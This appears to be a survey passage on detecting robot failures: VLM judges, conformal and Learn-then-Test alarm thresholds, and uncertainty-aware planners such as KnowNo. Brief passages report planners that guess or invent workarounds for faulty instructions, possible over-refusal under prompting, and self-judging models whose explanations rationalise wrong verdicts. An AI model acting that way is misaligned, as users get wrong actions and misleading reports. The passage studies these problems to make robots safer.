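Explanations take a lot of work because a person has to write each one, while a warehouse robot's logs can often provide the outcome of an attempt. *Self-Refining Vision Language Model for Robotic Failure Detection and Reasoning* (Qi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes ARMOR, a system designed to learn from many attempts labelled only with an outcome and a few with a written explanation.

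ARMOR has one output for the verdict and another for the explanation. In each round, it receives the video again along with its previous verdict and explanation, and produces new ones. It runs several of these sequences in parallel and keeps the one with the lowest uncertainty:

uncertainty = H(verdict) + λ H(explanation)

H is the entropy, as in FIPER, but calculated over the possible verdicts or words. The weight given to the explanation is λ. A verdict with a probability of 50% has an entropy of 1 bit, and one with 90% has 0.47 bits. ARMOR stops when another round no longer reduces the total.

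The table shows the share of correct verdicts. The conventional model trained only on the examples with explanations, and Claude 3.7, a general-purpose model, received three worked examples:

| Test | ARMOR | Conventional training | Claude 3.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLBench, simulated | 92% | 64% | 56% |
| ManiSkill, simulated | 99% | 79% | 63% |
| Sparrow, real warehouse | 73% | 52% | 65% |
| ARMBench, real warehouse | 73% | 64% | 65% |

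ARMOR's lead over Claude is much smaller in the warehouses, where failures are more varied than the scripted ones in the simulators.

The extra rounds mostly improve the explanations. On RLBench, another language model scored how well the explanations matched the correct ones, and the score rose from 0.48 to 0.68 after one revision and to 0.72 after three. The verdicts changed less. A version with the two outputs but no revision already gave the correct verdict 90% of the time.

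Qi and colleagues observed that the explanation usually changes to fit the verdict, which tends to be the more reliable of the two. If the verdict is wrong, revising the explanation to match it could produce a consistent account of something that never happened. Even when the verdict is right, the explanation may give the wrong cause.

### Failures in long household tasks

*FAER* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests how well VLMs can explain and correct a failure as well as detect it. The benchmark contains 3,323 simulated episodes of household tasks, such as putting groceries in the fridge, in which the agent drops an object, fails to grasp it or looks for it in the wrong place. The model receives the action history and four images of the latest event. It must judge whether something went wrong, classify the failure, describe it in a few words and choose the next action. Each question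 after the first includes the model's earlier answers.

Half of the test cases contain no failure, so a model that never reported one would get about 50% on detection. The first column below gives the share of failures that the model noticed, and the others give its accuracy on the four questions:

| Model | Failures noticed | Detection | Classification | Description | Correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
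| GPT-4o | 72% | 71% | 75% | 60% | 77% |
| Gemini 3 Flash preview | 67% | 71% | 81% | 44% | 69% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 46% | 59% | 75% | 32% | 74% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 40% | 62% | 67% | 36% | 63% |
| InternVL3-38B | 4% | 52% | 57% | 40% | 57% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.2% | 50% | 50% | 11% | 50% |
| Llama 3.2 11B | 93% | 51% | 34% | 3% | 36% |

(Song and colleagues write that GPT-4o did best on all four questions, but their detailed results put Gemini 3 Flash preview slightly ahead on detection and clearly ahead on classification.)

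Most of the models were biased towards reporting no failure, but Llama 3.2 reported a failure in nearly every case. The models in use at the end of 2026 are newer and may do better.

The hard part was identifying what had happened from the images. When GPT-4o was given the correct answers to the first three questions, it chose the right next action 99.7% of the time, and it did just as well without any images. Once told that the agent has dropped the cereal, the model hardly needs a picture to decide that the agent should pick it up. Without images, however, its detection accuracy was only 54%. Real failures may need less obvious corrections than these three types do.

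### Scoring progress frame by frame

A judge that compares images from before and after a step gives one verdict per step. Robometer, the VLM that Bhardwaj and colleagues compared with their probes, instead estimates how much of the task is complete at each frame. Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) trained it on more than a million recordings from 21 types of robot.

As with Progress Probes, the progress labels for a successful demonstration come from elapsed time. A failed attempt has no such label, since a robot that lifts the mug and then drops it may end up further from the goal than it was halfway through. Robometer therefore also learns from pairs of videos, where it only has to predict which one did the task better:

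loss = −log p(better video)

SAFE-LSTM trains with the same kind of loss, applied to single steps. Some video pairs show a success and a failure at the same task. Others include a video of a different task, or a successful video played partly backwards so that the robot appears to undo its work. Every video in a pair has eight frames, so the model can't use length as a clue.

Liang and colleagues measured how well the final scores ranked failed, mediocre and successful attempts at the same task, on a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking and 0 is chance. Training on progress alone gave 0.31. Adding comparisons raised this to 0.54, and including failed attempts in the comparisons raised it to 0.64.

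To detect failures, they looked for progress that stalled, fell or went back and forth. Robometer averaged an F1 score of 0.81 on 100 real attempts in unfamiliar scenes, compared with 0.74 for RoboReward, an earlier model of the same kind, and 0.33 for GPT-5 mini. It needed no examples from the seven tasks. But in the simulator that Bhardwaj and colleagues used, Robometer did poorly until they fine-tuned it.

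*RoboMonitor* (Ajith, Narayanan and colleagues, 2026) is an attempt to train a monitor with fewer labelled examples. The model first learns from 25 hours of unlabelled, ordinary robot recordings. Given recent images and the robot's next commands, it predicts what the cameras will show a moment later, as image features rather than pixels. It also infers the commands from how the scene changed. Through these two tasks, it learns what the robot's actions normally do.

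It then trains on a small set of attempts in which people have marked the current phase, such as picking or placing, along with failures and completion. Part of this training penalizes predictions that jump between phases, because a monitor that alternates between "pick" and "place" during a single action is of little use to a planner. For a standard VLM, the full procedure reduced false phase changes from 15% to 5%.

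The table compares RoboMonitor with two VLMs that received the same labelled attempts and with Gemini Robotics ER 2, a robotics model from July 2026 that saw only a few examples in its prompt. Average precision summarizes how many failure alarms are correct over all possible thresholds, with 100% as a perfect score:

| Monitor | Labelled attempts | Phase accuracy | Average precision on failures |
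|---|---|---|---|
| RoboMonitor | 52 | 93% | 46% |
| Robometer | 52 | 89% | 59% |
| Qwen3-VL | 52 | 87% | 46% |
| RoboMonitor | 100 | 94% | 72% |
| Robometer | 100 | 92% | 68% |
| Qwen3-VL | 100 | 91% | 61% |
| Gemini Robotics ER 2 | – | 75% | 33% |

RoboMonitor saves labels for recognizing phases, but not for detecting failures. With 52 labelled attempts, Robometer was clearly better at that.

Ajith and colleagues also let RoboMonitor trigger preprogrammed recovery movements. On a real two-armed robot that packed reels into a box, it detected 15 of 18 failures, and the robot recovered from 13 of them and finished 35 of 40 trials. In a simulated sorting task, it detected 11 of 12 failures, and the robot finished 39 of 40 trials. RoboMonitor never triggered a recovery by mistake. It had been trained on both tasks, so these trials don't test it on new tasks.

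### Judging unfamiliar robots

VLMs are attractive mainly because they might work on a new task or robot without new training. *FailBench* (2026) tests this with 2,197 attempts from 14 public sources, 12 of which used real robots. Every detector trained specifically on robot failures did worse than all the general-purpose models except the smallest. Five of these detectors could be compared directly with the general-purpose models they were built from, and all five did worse.

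This seems to contradict the gains that the specialists' developers report. One explanation in *FailBench* is that a model trained on artificial failures can learn to recognize the procedure that produced them. For example, when the software that creates Guardian's training data replaces the last image with the first, the two are identical, which almost never happens with a real camera. A model could learn to look for identical images, which wouldn't help it on a real robot. Guardian did improve on its base model in real-robot tests, so training on artificial failures can work, but a good result on failures similar to the training data is weak evidence that it has worked.

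Real training data doesn't guarantee that a judge will transfer either. *RoboJev* (Chen, 2026) trained a VLM on 52,598 recorded episodes. On new episodes with a familiar type of robot, its balanced accuracy was 95% and its AUROC was 0.993. On robots and laboratories it had not seen, its AUROC was 0.890, slightly below the 0.900 the same VLM scored without this training. Such a model would help a company with many copies of one robot, but someone with an unfamiliar robot might do just as well with a general-purpose VLM.

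### Failures that the images don't show

Vision-language models are fairly reliable judges when they can infer a failure from which object moved, but they do little better than chance when success depends on physical contact. No model in *FailBench* exceeded a balanced accuracy of 0.60 on assembly tasks that depend on contact, where a fully inserted plug can look the same as one that is a millimetre short.

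Liang and colleagues acknowledge that Robometer has no information about contact forces or grasp stability and may miss problems with either until they become visible. A better VLM wouldn't solve this if the images don't contain the information. A force sensor in the wrist might, and even the position of the fingers can show that a gripper has closed on nothing.

Other failures are visible but small. Robometer's F1 score was 0.94 for moving a banana but 0.58 for folding a towel, where success and failure look more alike. Guardian classified a failed grasp of a plate as successful. Image format matters too. When Pacaud and colleagues combined the camera views into a single picture, as AHA does, accuracy on executed steps fell from 83% to 74%.

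### How long a verdict takes

The judges differ greatly in speed:

| Judge | Time per verdict |
|---|---|
| RoboMonitor | 0.18 to 0.20 s |
| Guardian, verdict only | 0.68 s |
| Guardian, with reasoning | 4.3 s |
| ARMOR, first answer | 8.0 s |
| ARMOR, after three revisions | 11.0 s |

(The hardware also differed, from a single workstation card for RoboMonitor to eight data-centre processors for ARMOR.)

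A judge that needs an image from after the step also has to wait for the step to end. If the robot drops the mug two seconds into a ten-second movement, Guardian can't give its reasoned verdict until 14.3 seconds after the movement began, more than 12 seconds after the drop. RoboMonitor checks continuously and could react much sooner, but it outputs only a phase and two probabilities, so the planner gets no explanation of what went wrong. Guardian can keep part of the benefit of reasoning without the delay of writing it out. A version trained with written reasoning that gave only verdicts in use was correct on 83% of plans, compared with 78% for a version trained without it.

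### When the planner judges its own work

Using one VLM as both planner and judge is convenient, but the judge then shares the planner's mistakes. Suppose the planner mistakes a blue cup for the requested red one in 10 of 100 tasks. A judge whose mistakes are independent of the planner's and who misses 10% of such errors would overlook one of them. If the judge is the same VLM with the same camera images, it might repeat the confusion in eight of the ten cases and wrongly confirm that the robot has picked up the red cup.

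Asking the VLM to explain its verdict may not expose a mistake, because if it misread the image, its explanation can match the wrong verdict. A separate model helps to the extent that it misreads different scenes. If both models use the same camera and a mirror or a box hides the cup, a second viewpoint would probably help more than a second model.

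## When should the alarm sound, and how reliable is it?

A failure score becomes an alarm when it rises above a threshold. In the earlier table of ten mug rollouts, the threshold was 0.7. The same scores give different results with other thresholds:

| Threshold | Failures detected | Successes with a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 0.35 | 4 of 4 | 2 of 6 |
| 0.70 | 3 of 4 | 1 of 6 |
| 0.85 | 2 of 4 | 0 of 6 |

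Lowering the alarm threshold catches more failures but causes more needless stops. It also tends to give earlier alarms, because a rising score reaches the threshold sooner. Reducing both missed failures and needless stops requires a score that better separates failures from normal operation.

Which error matters more depends on what the alarm triggers, so Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues recommend evaluating a monitor together with the interventions it triggers.

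### Setting a threshold from twenty successes

A score of 0.7 can mean different things on different monitors, since one may give it to an ordinary grasp and another only to a dropped mug. With conformal prediction, developers choose α, the share of successful rollouts in which they would accept a false alarm, rather than a threshold score. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) explains the general method, which can also produce sets of possible answers, such as candidate plans.

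To calibrate an alarm, the developers collect n new successful rollouts, record the highest score in each and sort these peaks from low to high. The threshold is the k-th smallest peak, where the brackets mean rounding up:

k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉

Suppose twenty successful mug rollouts have these peaks:

0.05, 0.08, 0.10, 0.12, 0.15, 0.17, 0.20, 0.22, 0.25, 0.27, 0.30, 0.32, 0.35, 0.38, 0.41, 0.45, 0.50, 0.58, 0.66, 0.82

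For a false-alarm rate of at most 10%, the threshold must be the 19th value, 0.66, because 21 × 0.9 = 18.9, which rounds up to 19.

To see why this works, imagine one more successful rollout under the same conditions. Its peak could fall below all twenty values, between any two neighbours or above them all, so it has 21 possible positions. If the new rollout differs from the others only by chance, each position is equally likely. Only the top two positions are above 0.66, so the probability of a false alarm is 2/21, or 9.5%.

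Setting the threshold at the 18th value would leave three positions above it and give a false-alarm probability of 14%, even though 90% of the peaks are no higher than that value. *Robot-WATCHDOG* (2026) describes a failure detector calibrated with an uncorrected quantile like this, so it treats the detector's error level as approximate.

The formula also shows when there are too few rollouts. With α = 0.04, k would be 21, but there are only twenty peaks, so the monitor would never raise an alarm. A 10% limit needs at least nine successful rollouts, and a 1% limit needs at least 99.

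The 9.5% is an average over all the sets of twenty rollouts that the developers might have collected. They have only one set, and its rollouts may be unusually smooth. If the twenty rollouts are independent, there is a 39% chance that the chosen threshold's actual false-alarm rate is above 10%, and a 7% chance that it is above 20%.

### When new rollouts don't resemble the old ones

The argument about the 21 positions assumes that the rollouts are exchangeable. *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) defines exchangeability as having a joint distribution that stays the same when the order changes. If the new rollout is in a darker kitchen, its peak may be more likely to land at the top, and the 9.5% no longer applies.

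This assumption can easily fail for robots. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026) lists worn hardware, drifting sensors, changes in the environment and differences in how operators behave as causes. Robot data are also correlated over time. Using one peak per rollout avoids treating neighbouring steps as separate examples, but ten rollouts from the same afternoon may still resemble each other more than they resemble rollouts from the next month.

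The calibration rollouts should also be separate from the rollouts used to train the monitor. Römer and colleagues say the bound for their monitor, FIPER, strictly requires this, but they used the same rollouts for both because it worked well in their experiments. A novelty detector usually gives lower scores to observations it trained on, so reusing the rollouts could make the threshold too low.

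Even when the assumption holds, the bound applies only to the false-alarm rate averaged over all tasks. A monitor could average 10% across equal numbers of successful mug and towel rollouts while raising false alarms in 1% of the mug rollouts and 19% of the towel rollouts.

### Thresholds that change during the task

Scores often rise and fall in a regular pattern during a task, even when nothing goes wrong. They may be low while the arm moves through empty space and higher while the fingers close around a handle. A constant threshold has to be high enough to avoid false alarms during the grasp, so it may miss a lower score that is still unusual for another part of the task.

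*SAFE* and Ma and colleagues use functional conformal prediction, which lets the threshold follow this pattern. In a simple version, some of the successful rollouts provide the average score at each moment. For each of the others, the developers record the largest amount by which its score exceeded that average at any time. They then apply the conformal rule to these amounts to get a margin, which they add to the average. With an invented margin of 0.20, the thresholds might be:

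| Phase | Average score in successes | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| Grasping | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| Carrying | 0.20 | 0.40 |

A score of 0.45 is then normal during the grasp but triggers an alarm while the robot carries the mug.

The margin comes from the largest deviation in each rollout, so the false-alarm bound covers the whole attempt. Taking the 90% quantile of the scores separately at each step would be simpler, but it would give each successful rollout many chances to raise a false alarm. With 20 independent steps and a 10% chance at each, 88% of successful rollouts would raise at least one. The true figure would be lower because real steps are correlated.

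Römer and colleagues compared the options for FIPER, averaged over false-alarm targets of 1 to 10%:

| Threshold | Failures detected | Successes with a false alarm | Detection time (share of time limit) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 59% | 13% | 0.45 |
| Band around the average | 72% | 16% | 0.47 |
| Separate quantile at each step | 91% | 35% | 0.30 |

The separate quantiles, which FIPER uses for its main results, have no bound for the whole rollout. The other two do, but they also exceeded their targets, probably because many test rollouts used changed set-ups.

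### Why a limit on false alarms isn't enough

A broken monitor might score each rollout with a random number between 0 and 1, drawn at the start. Given enough successful rollouts, conformal calibration for a 10% false-alarm rate would set the threshold near 0.9. The monitor would then raise an alarm in about 10% of successes, as intended, but would catch only about 10% of failures.

Angelopoulos and Bates explain that the guarantee holds for any score, but its usefulness depends on how good the score is. Römer and colleagues acknowledge that their bound doesn't cover missed failures and that covering them would require failure data.

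### Testing thresholds against two limits

Podolinsky and colleagues collected such data for their probe, VLA-TuG. They calibrate it with a method from *Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021). The developers choose three numbers: the highest acceptable false-alarm rate α, the lowest acceptable early-detection rate β, and the risk δ that the resulting guarantee is wrong. A detection counts as early if the alarm sounds at or before the failure onset.

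The method starts by assuming that a candidate threshold violates at least one of the two limits, and accepts the threshold only if the calibration data make this very unlikely. Suppose there are 80 successes and 100 failures, with α = 20% and β = 35%. One threshold gives six false alarms and 50 early detections.

- If the true false-alarm rate were 20%, we would expect 16 false alarms. Six or fewer would occur only 0.18% of the time.
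- If the true early-detection rate were 35%, we would expect 35 early detections. Fifty or more would occur only about 0.15% of the time.

The larger of these probabilities, 0.18%, is the threshold's p-value. Podolinsky and colleagues have 181 candidate thresholds, so some could pass by luck. Their software starts at 40 places in the list and moves up from each until a threshold fails. To keep the overall risk δ at 10%, each threshold needs a p-value of at most 10%/40, or 0.25%. The threshold in the example passes, but with seven false alarms its p-value would be 0.53% and it would fail.

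The test is therefore strict. An observed false-alarm rate of 7.5% is only just low enough to certify a limit of 20%. In return, the developers can be 90% confident that every accepted threshold meets both limits, instead of knowing only that the false-alarm rate is acceptable on average. They can pick the accepted threshold with the most early detections without weakening the guarantee.

If no threshold passes, the software abstains. This might happen if every threshold low enough for 50 early detections also caused 12 false alarms. Podolinsky and colleagues take abstention to mean that the monitor can't support the requested rates, but it can also result from having too few rollouts. Their real-robot calibration sets had only 12 to 14 successes. Even a monitor with no false alarms in 14 successes would fail the test for a 30% limit, because a monitor with a true false-alarm rate of 30%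 would do equally well 0.68% of the time, which is more than the test allows.

### How often an alarm is right

A robot's operator may care more about whether a particular alarm is real than about either error rate. The chance of a failure given an alarm depends on how often the robot fails as well as on α, the chance of an alarm given a success. So although *SAFE* describes an alarm as declaring a failure "with nominal confidence 1 − α", an alarm at α = 0.1 does not mean that the robot is 90% likely to fail.

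If π is the share of rollouts that fail, then π × β of all rollouts are failures with an alarm, and (1 − π) × α are successes with one. The probability that an alarm belongs to a failed rollout is therefore at least:

πβ / (πβ + (1 − π)α)

This is a lower bound because the true detection rate may be higher than β and the true false-alarm rate lower than α. With β = 0.6 and α = 0.1, the worst case for 1,000 rollouts is:

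| Rollouts that fail | Failures with an alarm | Successes with an alarm | Probability that an alarm is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 300 | 50 | 0.86 |
| 20% | 120 | 80 | 0.60 |
| 5% | 30 | 95 | 0.24 |

The same monitor's alarms are therefore less likely to be correct as the robot improves. When only 5% of rollouts fail, about three alarms in four could be false. To bring the probability that an alarm is correct back to 0.60, the developers would have to lower the false-alarm rate to about 2% while still detecting 60% of the failures.

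A correct alarm in this sense may still come too late. Early alarms are only some of the alarms in failed rollouts, so the formula gives a lower bound, but not the probability that the failure has yet to happen.

### Fourteen calibration runs

Podolinsky and colleagues tested the method in LIBERO-X with 14 runs, three on new tasks, three on new combinations and eight on new skills. Each run had 66 to 90 successes and 92 to 120 failures for calibration. They compared Learn-then-Test with the constant conformal threshold from the mug example and with the time-varying band, and used δ = 10%. The last three columns show the share of runs in which the false-alarm rate on unseen tasks stayed within the target:

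| False-alarm target | Early-detection target | Runs certified | Learn-then-Test | Constant conformal | Conformal band |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | – | 0 of 14 | – | 50% | 36% |
| 15% | 15% | 7 of 14 | 86% | 14% | 29% |
| 20% | 35% | 7 of 14 | 71% | 21% | 21% |
| 25% | 35% | 8 of 14 | 75% | 7% | 7% |
| 30% | 45% | 7 of 14 | 86% | 0% | 7% |
| 40% | 55% | 10 of 14 | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| 50% | 65% | 10 of 14 | 40% | 0% | 0% |

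(The early-detection targets and certified runs apply only to Learn-then-Test, and its percentages include only certified runs.)

On new rollouts of familiar tasks, every certified run met both targets. On unseen tasks, with false-alarm targets of 15 to 50%, certified runs met the target in 40 to 86% of cases, while the constant conformal threshold met it in at most 21%. Certified runs met the early-detection target in 57 to 90% of cases. Podolinsky and colleagues report the two targets separately, so the share of runs that met both on unseen tasks may be lower.

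Learn-then-Test abstained in four to seven of the 14 runs at targets of 15% and above. This range partly reflects the design, because for each false-alarm target the researchers reported the highest early-detection target they could certify in at least half of the runs. They couldn't certify a 10% false-alarm limit in any run. With 66 to 90 successes, a threshold could pass only if it caused at most one false alarm.

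The comparison makes the conformal methods look worse than they are. The constant threshold met its target in 57 to 71% of runs on familiar tasks, but its guarantee applies only to the average. In the mug example, a single threshold had a 39% chance of exceeding the limit. Learn-then-Test's results also exclude the runs in which it abstained, which were probably the harder ones.

Most of Learn-then-Test's advantage seems to come from choosing a stricter threshold for the same nominal target. With a 30% target, it averaged 24.5% false alarms and 50.6% early detections on unseen tasks. The constant conformal threshold with a 15% target averaged almost the same, at 25.8% and 50.7%. Learn-then-Test therefore gives a more cautious guarantee but doesn't make the probe better at distinguishing failures from successes.

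The samples are also small. A result of 86% is six runs out of seven, and 40% is four out of ten. The three runs on new tasks all used the same unseen tasks, as did the three on new combinations, so there were at most ten different sets of unseen tasks. No formal guarantee applies to the unseen tasks, because their rollouts aren't exchangeable with the calibration data.

For the certified targets, the lower bound on the probability that an alarm is right was between 58% and 71%. These bounds depend heavily on the failure rate in the calibration rollouts, which was about 58%. When both targets are 15%, α and β cancel out of the formula and the bound is no higher than the failure rate itself, π. With targets of 20% and 35%, the bound was 71%, but it would be only 8% for a robot that fails in 5% of its attempts.

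### Calibrating for expected changes

Developers who expect different conditions can include some of them in the calibration data. *SAFECAST* (Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues, 2026) reran policies with extra objects in the scene or reworded instructions. It added these rollouts to the data for training and calibrating a SAFE probe, then tested the probe under stronger changes, such as unfamiliar objects and different lighting.

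The F1 scores here are averaged over false-alarm targets from 10 to 90%. On a real arm controlled by π0, changing only the calibration data raised the average from 0.41 to 0.45, and changing the training data as well raised it to 0.54. With π0-FAST, both changes together raised it from 0.75 to 0.81. Most of these real rollouts failed, so a monitor that always reported a failure would have scored 0.73 for π0 and 0.77 for π0-FAST. The extra rollouts helped, but with π0 the monitor still did worse than one that always reported a failure.

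This approach also depends on guessing the changes correctly. Rajaprakash and colleagues use the altered rollouts only to get closer to the conditions they expect, and don't assume that these rollouts are exchangeable with the originals.

### Moving the threshold during deployment

A robot in use also produces new evidence, since someone usually finds out whether each attempt succeeded. Jadhav, Beriwala and colleagues (2026), in *Streaming Failure Forecasting*, use these outcomes to adjust the threshold τ after every successful rollout:

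- after a success with a false alarm: τ ← τ + η(1 − α)
- after a success without an alarm: τ ← τ − ηα

With α = 0.1 and a step size η of 0.05, a false alarm raises the threshold by 0.045 and a quiet success lowers it by 0.005. One false alarm therefore balances nine quiet successes, which gives a false-alarm rate of 10%.

This rule has a guarantee that doesn't require exchangeability. After N successes, the false-alarm rate so far differs from the target by at most (1 + η)/(ηN), or 21/N with these settings. This bound is about two percentage points after 1,000 successes but 21 points after 100, so the guarantee is of little use early on. It also covers only the cumulative rate, so the robot could have many false alarms in one week and very few in the next.

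In simulations where the lighting, objects, camera or hardware changed without warning, the overall false-alarm rate was 8.2 to 8.9%. When the lighting and objects changed together, it was 19 to 37%. Failures were common under those conditions, which probably left too few successes to correct the threshold quickly.

Updating only after successes turned out to be essential. When the researchers also updated the threshold after failures, each correct alarm pushed it up as if it were a false one. In one set of tests, false alarms fell to 0.5%, but the monitor detected only 29% of failures, compared with 94% under the success-only rule. (Both detection rates include late alarms.)

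A new threshold can't help if failures no longer score higher than successes. In recordings of four VLAs on real arms, a fixed monitor's average AUROC was 0.62 on the task it had trained on and 0.54 after a switch to another task or policy version. Jadhav and colleagues therefore also refit the monitor's last layer after every rollout, which raised the AUROC after the switch to 0.66. But before the switch, when nothing had changed, the updated monitor did worse than the fixed one, with an AUROC of 0.56.

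The monitor ran on recordings, not on a robot in use, and the recordings contained too few successes to test a 10% false-alarm limit. In all the main tests, alarms never interrupted an attempt, so the monitor could learn from every outcome. In use, an alarm may stop the robot, and then nobody finds out whether the attempt would have succeeded. For the monitor to keep learning which alarms are false, some attempts would have to continue after an alarm, which is reasonable for a robot sorting blocks but not for one holding a pan of hot oil.

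## How can an agent notice that its plan is wrong or uncertain?

A robot can carry out every movement well and still do the wrong thing. If someone asks for "the bowl" and the planner picks the wrong one of two, a monitor that checks for stalled or erratic movements won't detect the mistake, because the arm moves smoothly. The agent has to notice the error in the plan itself, preferably before it moves. Liang, Zhang and Fisac (2024) point out in *Introspective Planning* that some mistakes can't be corrected afterwards, such as ruining a plastic tray by baking bread on it.

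Guardian, the VLM judge, looks for faults in a plan from outside. The methods below mostly rely on the planner's own confidence or reasoning.

### Instructions that a robot shouldn't follow

Many faulty plans begin with a faulty instruction. *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (Yeke, Temirel and colleagues, 2026) pairs 1,250 images from robot datasets with 6,069 instructions that a robot should question or decline. Some mention an object that is missing from the scene or could be any of several. Others rest on a false assumption ("turn off the monitor" when it is already off), are physically impossible ("put the keyboard inside the cup") or require a sense of smell.

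Gemini 2.5 Flash held back most often, in 39.0% of cases. Gemini Robotics ER 1.6, a model built for planning robot tasks, did so in 16.5%. Across the six models tested, the rate was 41.3% when the object was missing but only 2.6% when several objects fitted the description. In that situation, the models usually picked one of the objects. More reasoning made GPT-5.4 less likely to hold back, perhaps because it used the extra steps to find workarounds. For example, when an instruction required a sense the robot lacked, the model often proposed squeezing or lifting the object instead.

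A prompt that explicitly allowed the planner to hold back, and gave examples, raised the rate at which it did so from 18.2% to 93.6% for Gemini Robotics ER and from 15.4% to 88.6% for GPT-5.4 Mini. But every instruction in the test was faulty, so a planner that refused everything would have scored 100%. The test didn't measure how often the prompted planners would also refuse sensible instructions.

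### Asking when more than one option remains

KnowNo, a method by Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, tries to make a robot ask only when it needs to. It works in four steps:

1. A language model receives the instruction and a text description of the scene and writes four possible next actions, labelled A to D. The software adds option E, "an option not listed here".
2. The model answers a multiple-choice question about which option is correct. Its probabilities for the five letters become the scores. (Comparing single letters avoids a bias that arises when the options are sentences of different lengths.)
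3. The software keeps every option whose score reaches a threshold set by conformal prediction.
4. If exactly one option remains, the robot carries it out. Otherwise it asks a person.

The threshold comes from tasks for which someone has marked the correct option. Suppose there are twenty such tasks, and the correct options' scores, from lowest to highest, are 0.05, 0.12, 0.22, 0.31 and so on. For a target of 85%, the threshold is the third-lowest score, 0.22. By the same reasoning as for alarm thresholds, the correct option in a new task stays in the set with a probability of 18/21, or about 86%.

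Now someone says "place the bowl in the microwave", and there is a plastic bowl and a metal bowl on the counter. The planner might give these scores:

| Option | Score |
|---|---|
| A: Put the plastic bowl in the microwave | 0.50 |
| B: Put the metal bowl in the microwave | 0.38 |
| C: Put both bowls in the microwave | 0.06 |
| D: Put the plastic bowl in the drawer | 0.04 |
| E: An option not listed here | 0.02 |

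A and B remain, so the robot asks which bowl the person means. If the instruction had mentioned the plastic bowl, A might have scored 0.93, and the robot would have gone ahead. A stricter target of 95% would lower the threshold to 0.05, and the robot would also offer to put both bowls in.

For plans with several steps, Ren and colleagues calibrate with the lowest score that a correct option received at any step, so the target applies to the whole plan. Labeling their 400 calibration tasks took between 1.5 and 4 hours.

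Their real-robot experiments used the language model PaLM 2. The baseline, Simple Set, adds options in order of their scores until the total reaches a limit, which the researchers adjusted to match KnowNo's rate of correct plans in simulation:

| Task and method | Correct plans | Completed tasks | Tasks with a question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting food, KnowNo | 76% | 74% | 92% |
| Sorting food, Simple Set | 76% | 72% | 100% |
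| Sorting food, never asking | 41% | 38% | 0% |
| Office kitchen, KnowNo | 87% | 76% | 67% |
| Office kitchen, Simple Set | 87% | 75% | 81% |
| Office kitchen, never asking | 62% | 51% | 0% |

KnowNo met its targets for correct plans (75% for sorting and 85% in the kitchen), although the robot asked for help in most tasks. The guarantee assumes that the text describes the scene correctly, that the robot can carry out the plan and that the person gives the right answer. In 11% of kitchen tasks, the plan was correct but the robot didn't complete it.

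The guarantee still holds with a poor planner, but the robot asks for help more often. With GPT-3.5, which tended to favour options D and E, KnowNo still met its target but asked for help in 86% of the kitchen tasks. *CoFineLLM* (2025) fine-tunes the language model so that fewer options remain, and reports that this reduced requests for help.

*AmbiK* (Ivanova, Bakaeva and colleagues, 2025) tested KnowNo and two other conformal methods on harder tasks, using GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and two Llama models. The tasks came from 1,000 pairs of kitchen instructions that differ in one detail, such as pouring coffee into "a ceramic mug" or just "a mug" when there are several. The agents typically either always asked for clarification or never did, whether or not the instruction was ambiguous. The GPT models often put nearly all their probability on one option, so the agent had no alternatives to ask about.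 Simply telling the model to label its answer "certain" or "uncertain" worked better in most cases. These models are now old, but Yeke and colleagues found the same tendency to guess in models from 2026.

### Worked examples of doubt

A planner that considered safety wouldn't need to ask whether to put the metal bowl or the plastic one in the microwave, because metal isn't safe there. If there were also a ceramic bowl, the planner should ask, but only about the plastic and ceramic ones.

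Introspective planning tries to produce this kind of reasoning by showing the planner worked examples. Liang and colleagues created these from 400 tasks for which people had identified the valid options. For each task, a language model wrote candidate actions, was given the valid options and explained why they were valid. When a new task arrives, the software finds the three examples with the most similar instructions and adds them to the prompt. The planner then reasons in the same way and either names the valid options directly or scores them for conformal prediction.

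Starting from human answers seems to matter. Two similar methods that had the model explain its own answers did little better than ordinary prompting, because the stored explanations were often misleading.

The next table compares the two versions with KnowNo on 200 household tasks that included safety risks, all using GPT-4 Turbo. The target for the conformal methods was 85%:

| Measure | KnowNo | Introspective, conformal | Introspective, direct |
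|---|---|---|---|
| Intended action among the options kept | 84.5% | 87.5% | 96.5% |
| Clear tasks with a needless question | 51.3% | 6.4% | 0.0% |
| Wrong when the planner was certain | 35.3% | 21.6% | 3.8% |
| Unsafe action among the options kept | 7.0% | 3.0% | 0.5% |
| Unsafe action without asking | 1.0% | 1.5% | 0.5% |

Needless questions fell the most and almost disappeared. The effect on safety is less clear. The planner offered unsafe options less often, but the last row amounts to only two, three and one of the 200 tasks, too few to compare. The direct version did best on every measure in the table, but only the conformal version has a statistical guarantee, so a developer may have to choose between a guarantee and better average results.

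Liang and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't distinguish between types of uncertainty, which call for different remedies. A robot that is unsure which bowl a person wants can ask them, but one that is unsure because its image is blurred needs to look again.

### Separating doubts about the scene from doubts about the plan

*Know Where You're Uncertain When Planning with Multimodal Foundation Models* (Bhatt, Yang and colleagues, 2024) measures perception uncertainty separately from decision uncertainty. Perception uncertainty is about what the image shows, and decision uncertainty is about whether the plan follows the rules of the task. Most of the paper's tests involve driving, where the VLM LLaVA is given images of the road and writes a short plan, such as waiting for a green light and then turning right.

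Both measures use the same idea, which can be written as:

score = share of calibration examples in which the correct answer had at least as much confidence as the runner-up has now

(Bhatt and colleagues call the results uncertainty scores, but a higher score means that the model is more certain.)

For perception, the answers are types of object. Suppose the vision model gives "pedestrian" a confidence of 0.60 and its second choice, "signpost", 0.30. If the correct type had a confidence of at least 0.30 for 80% of the calibration objects, the score is 0.80. In deep shadow, those confidences might be 0.48 and 0.45. If the correct type had a confidence of at least 0.45 for only 65% of the calibration objects, the score would be 0.65. The calibration data were about 3,000 labelled objects in 542 simulated images.

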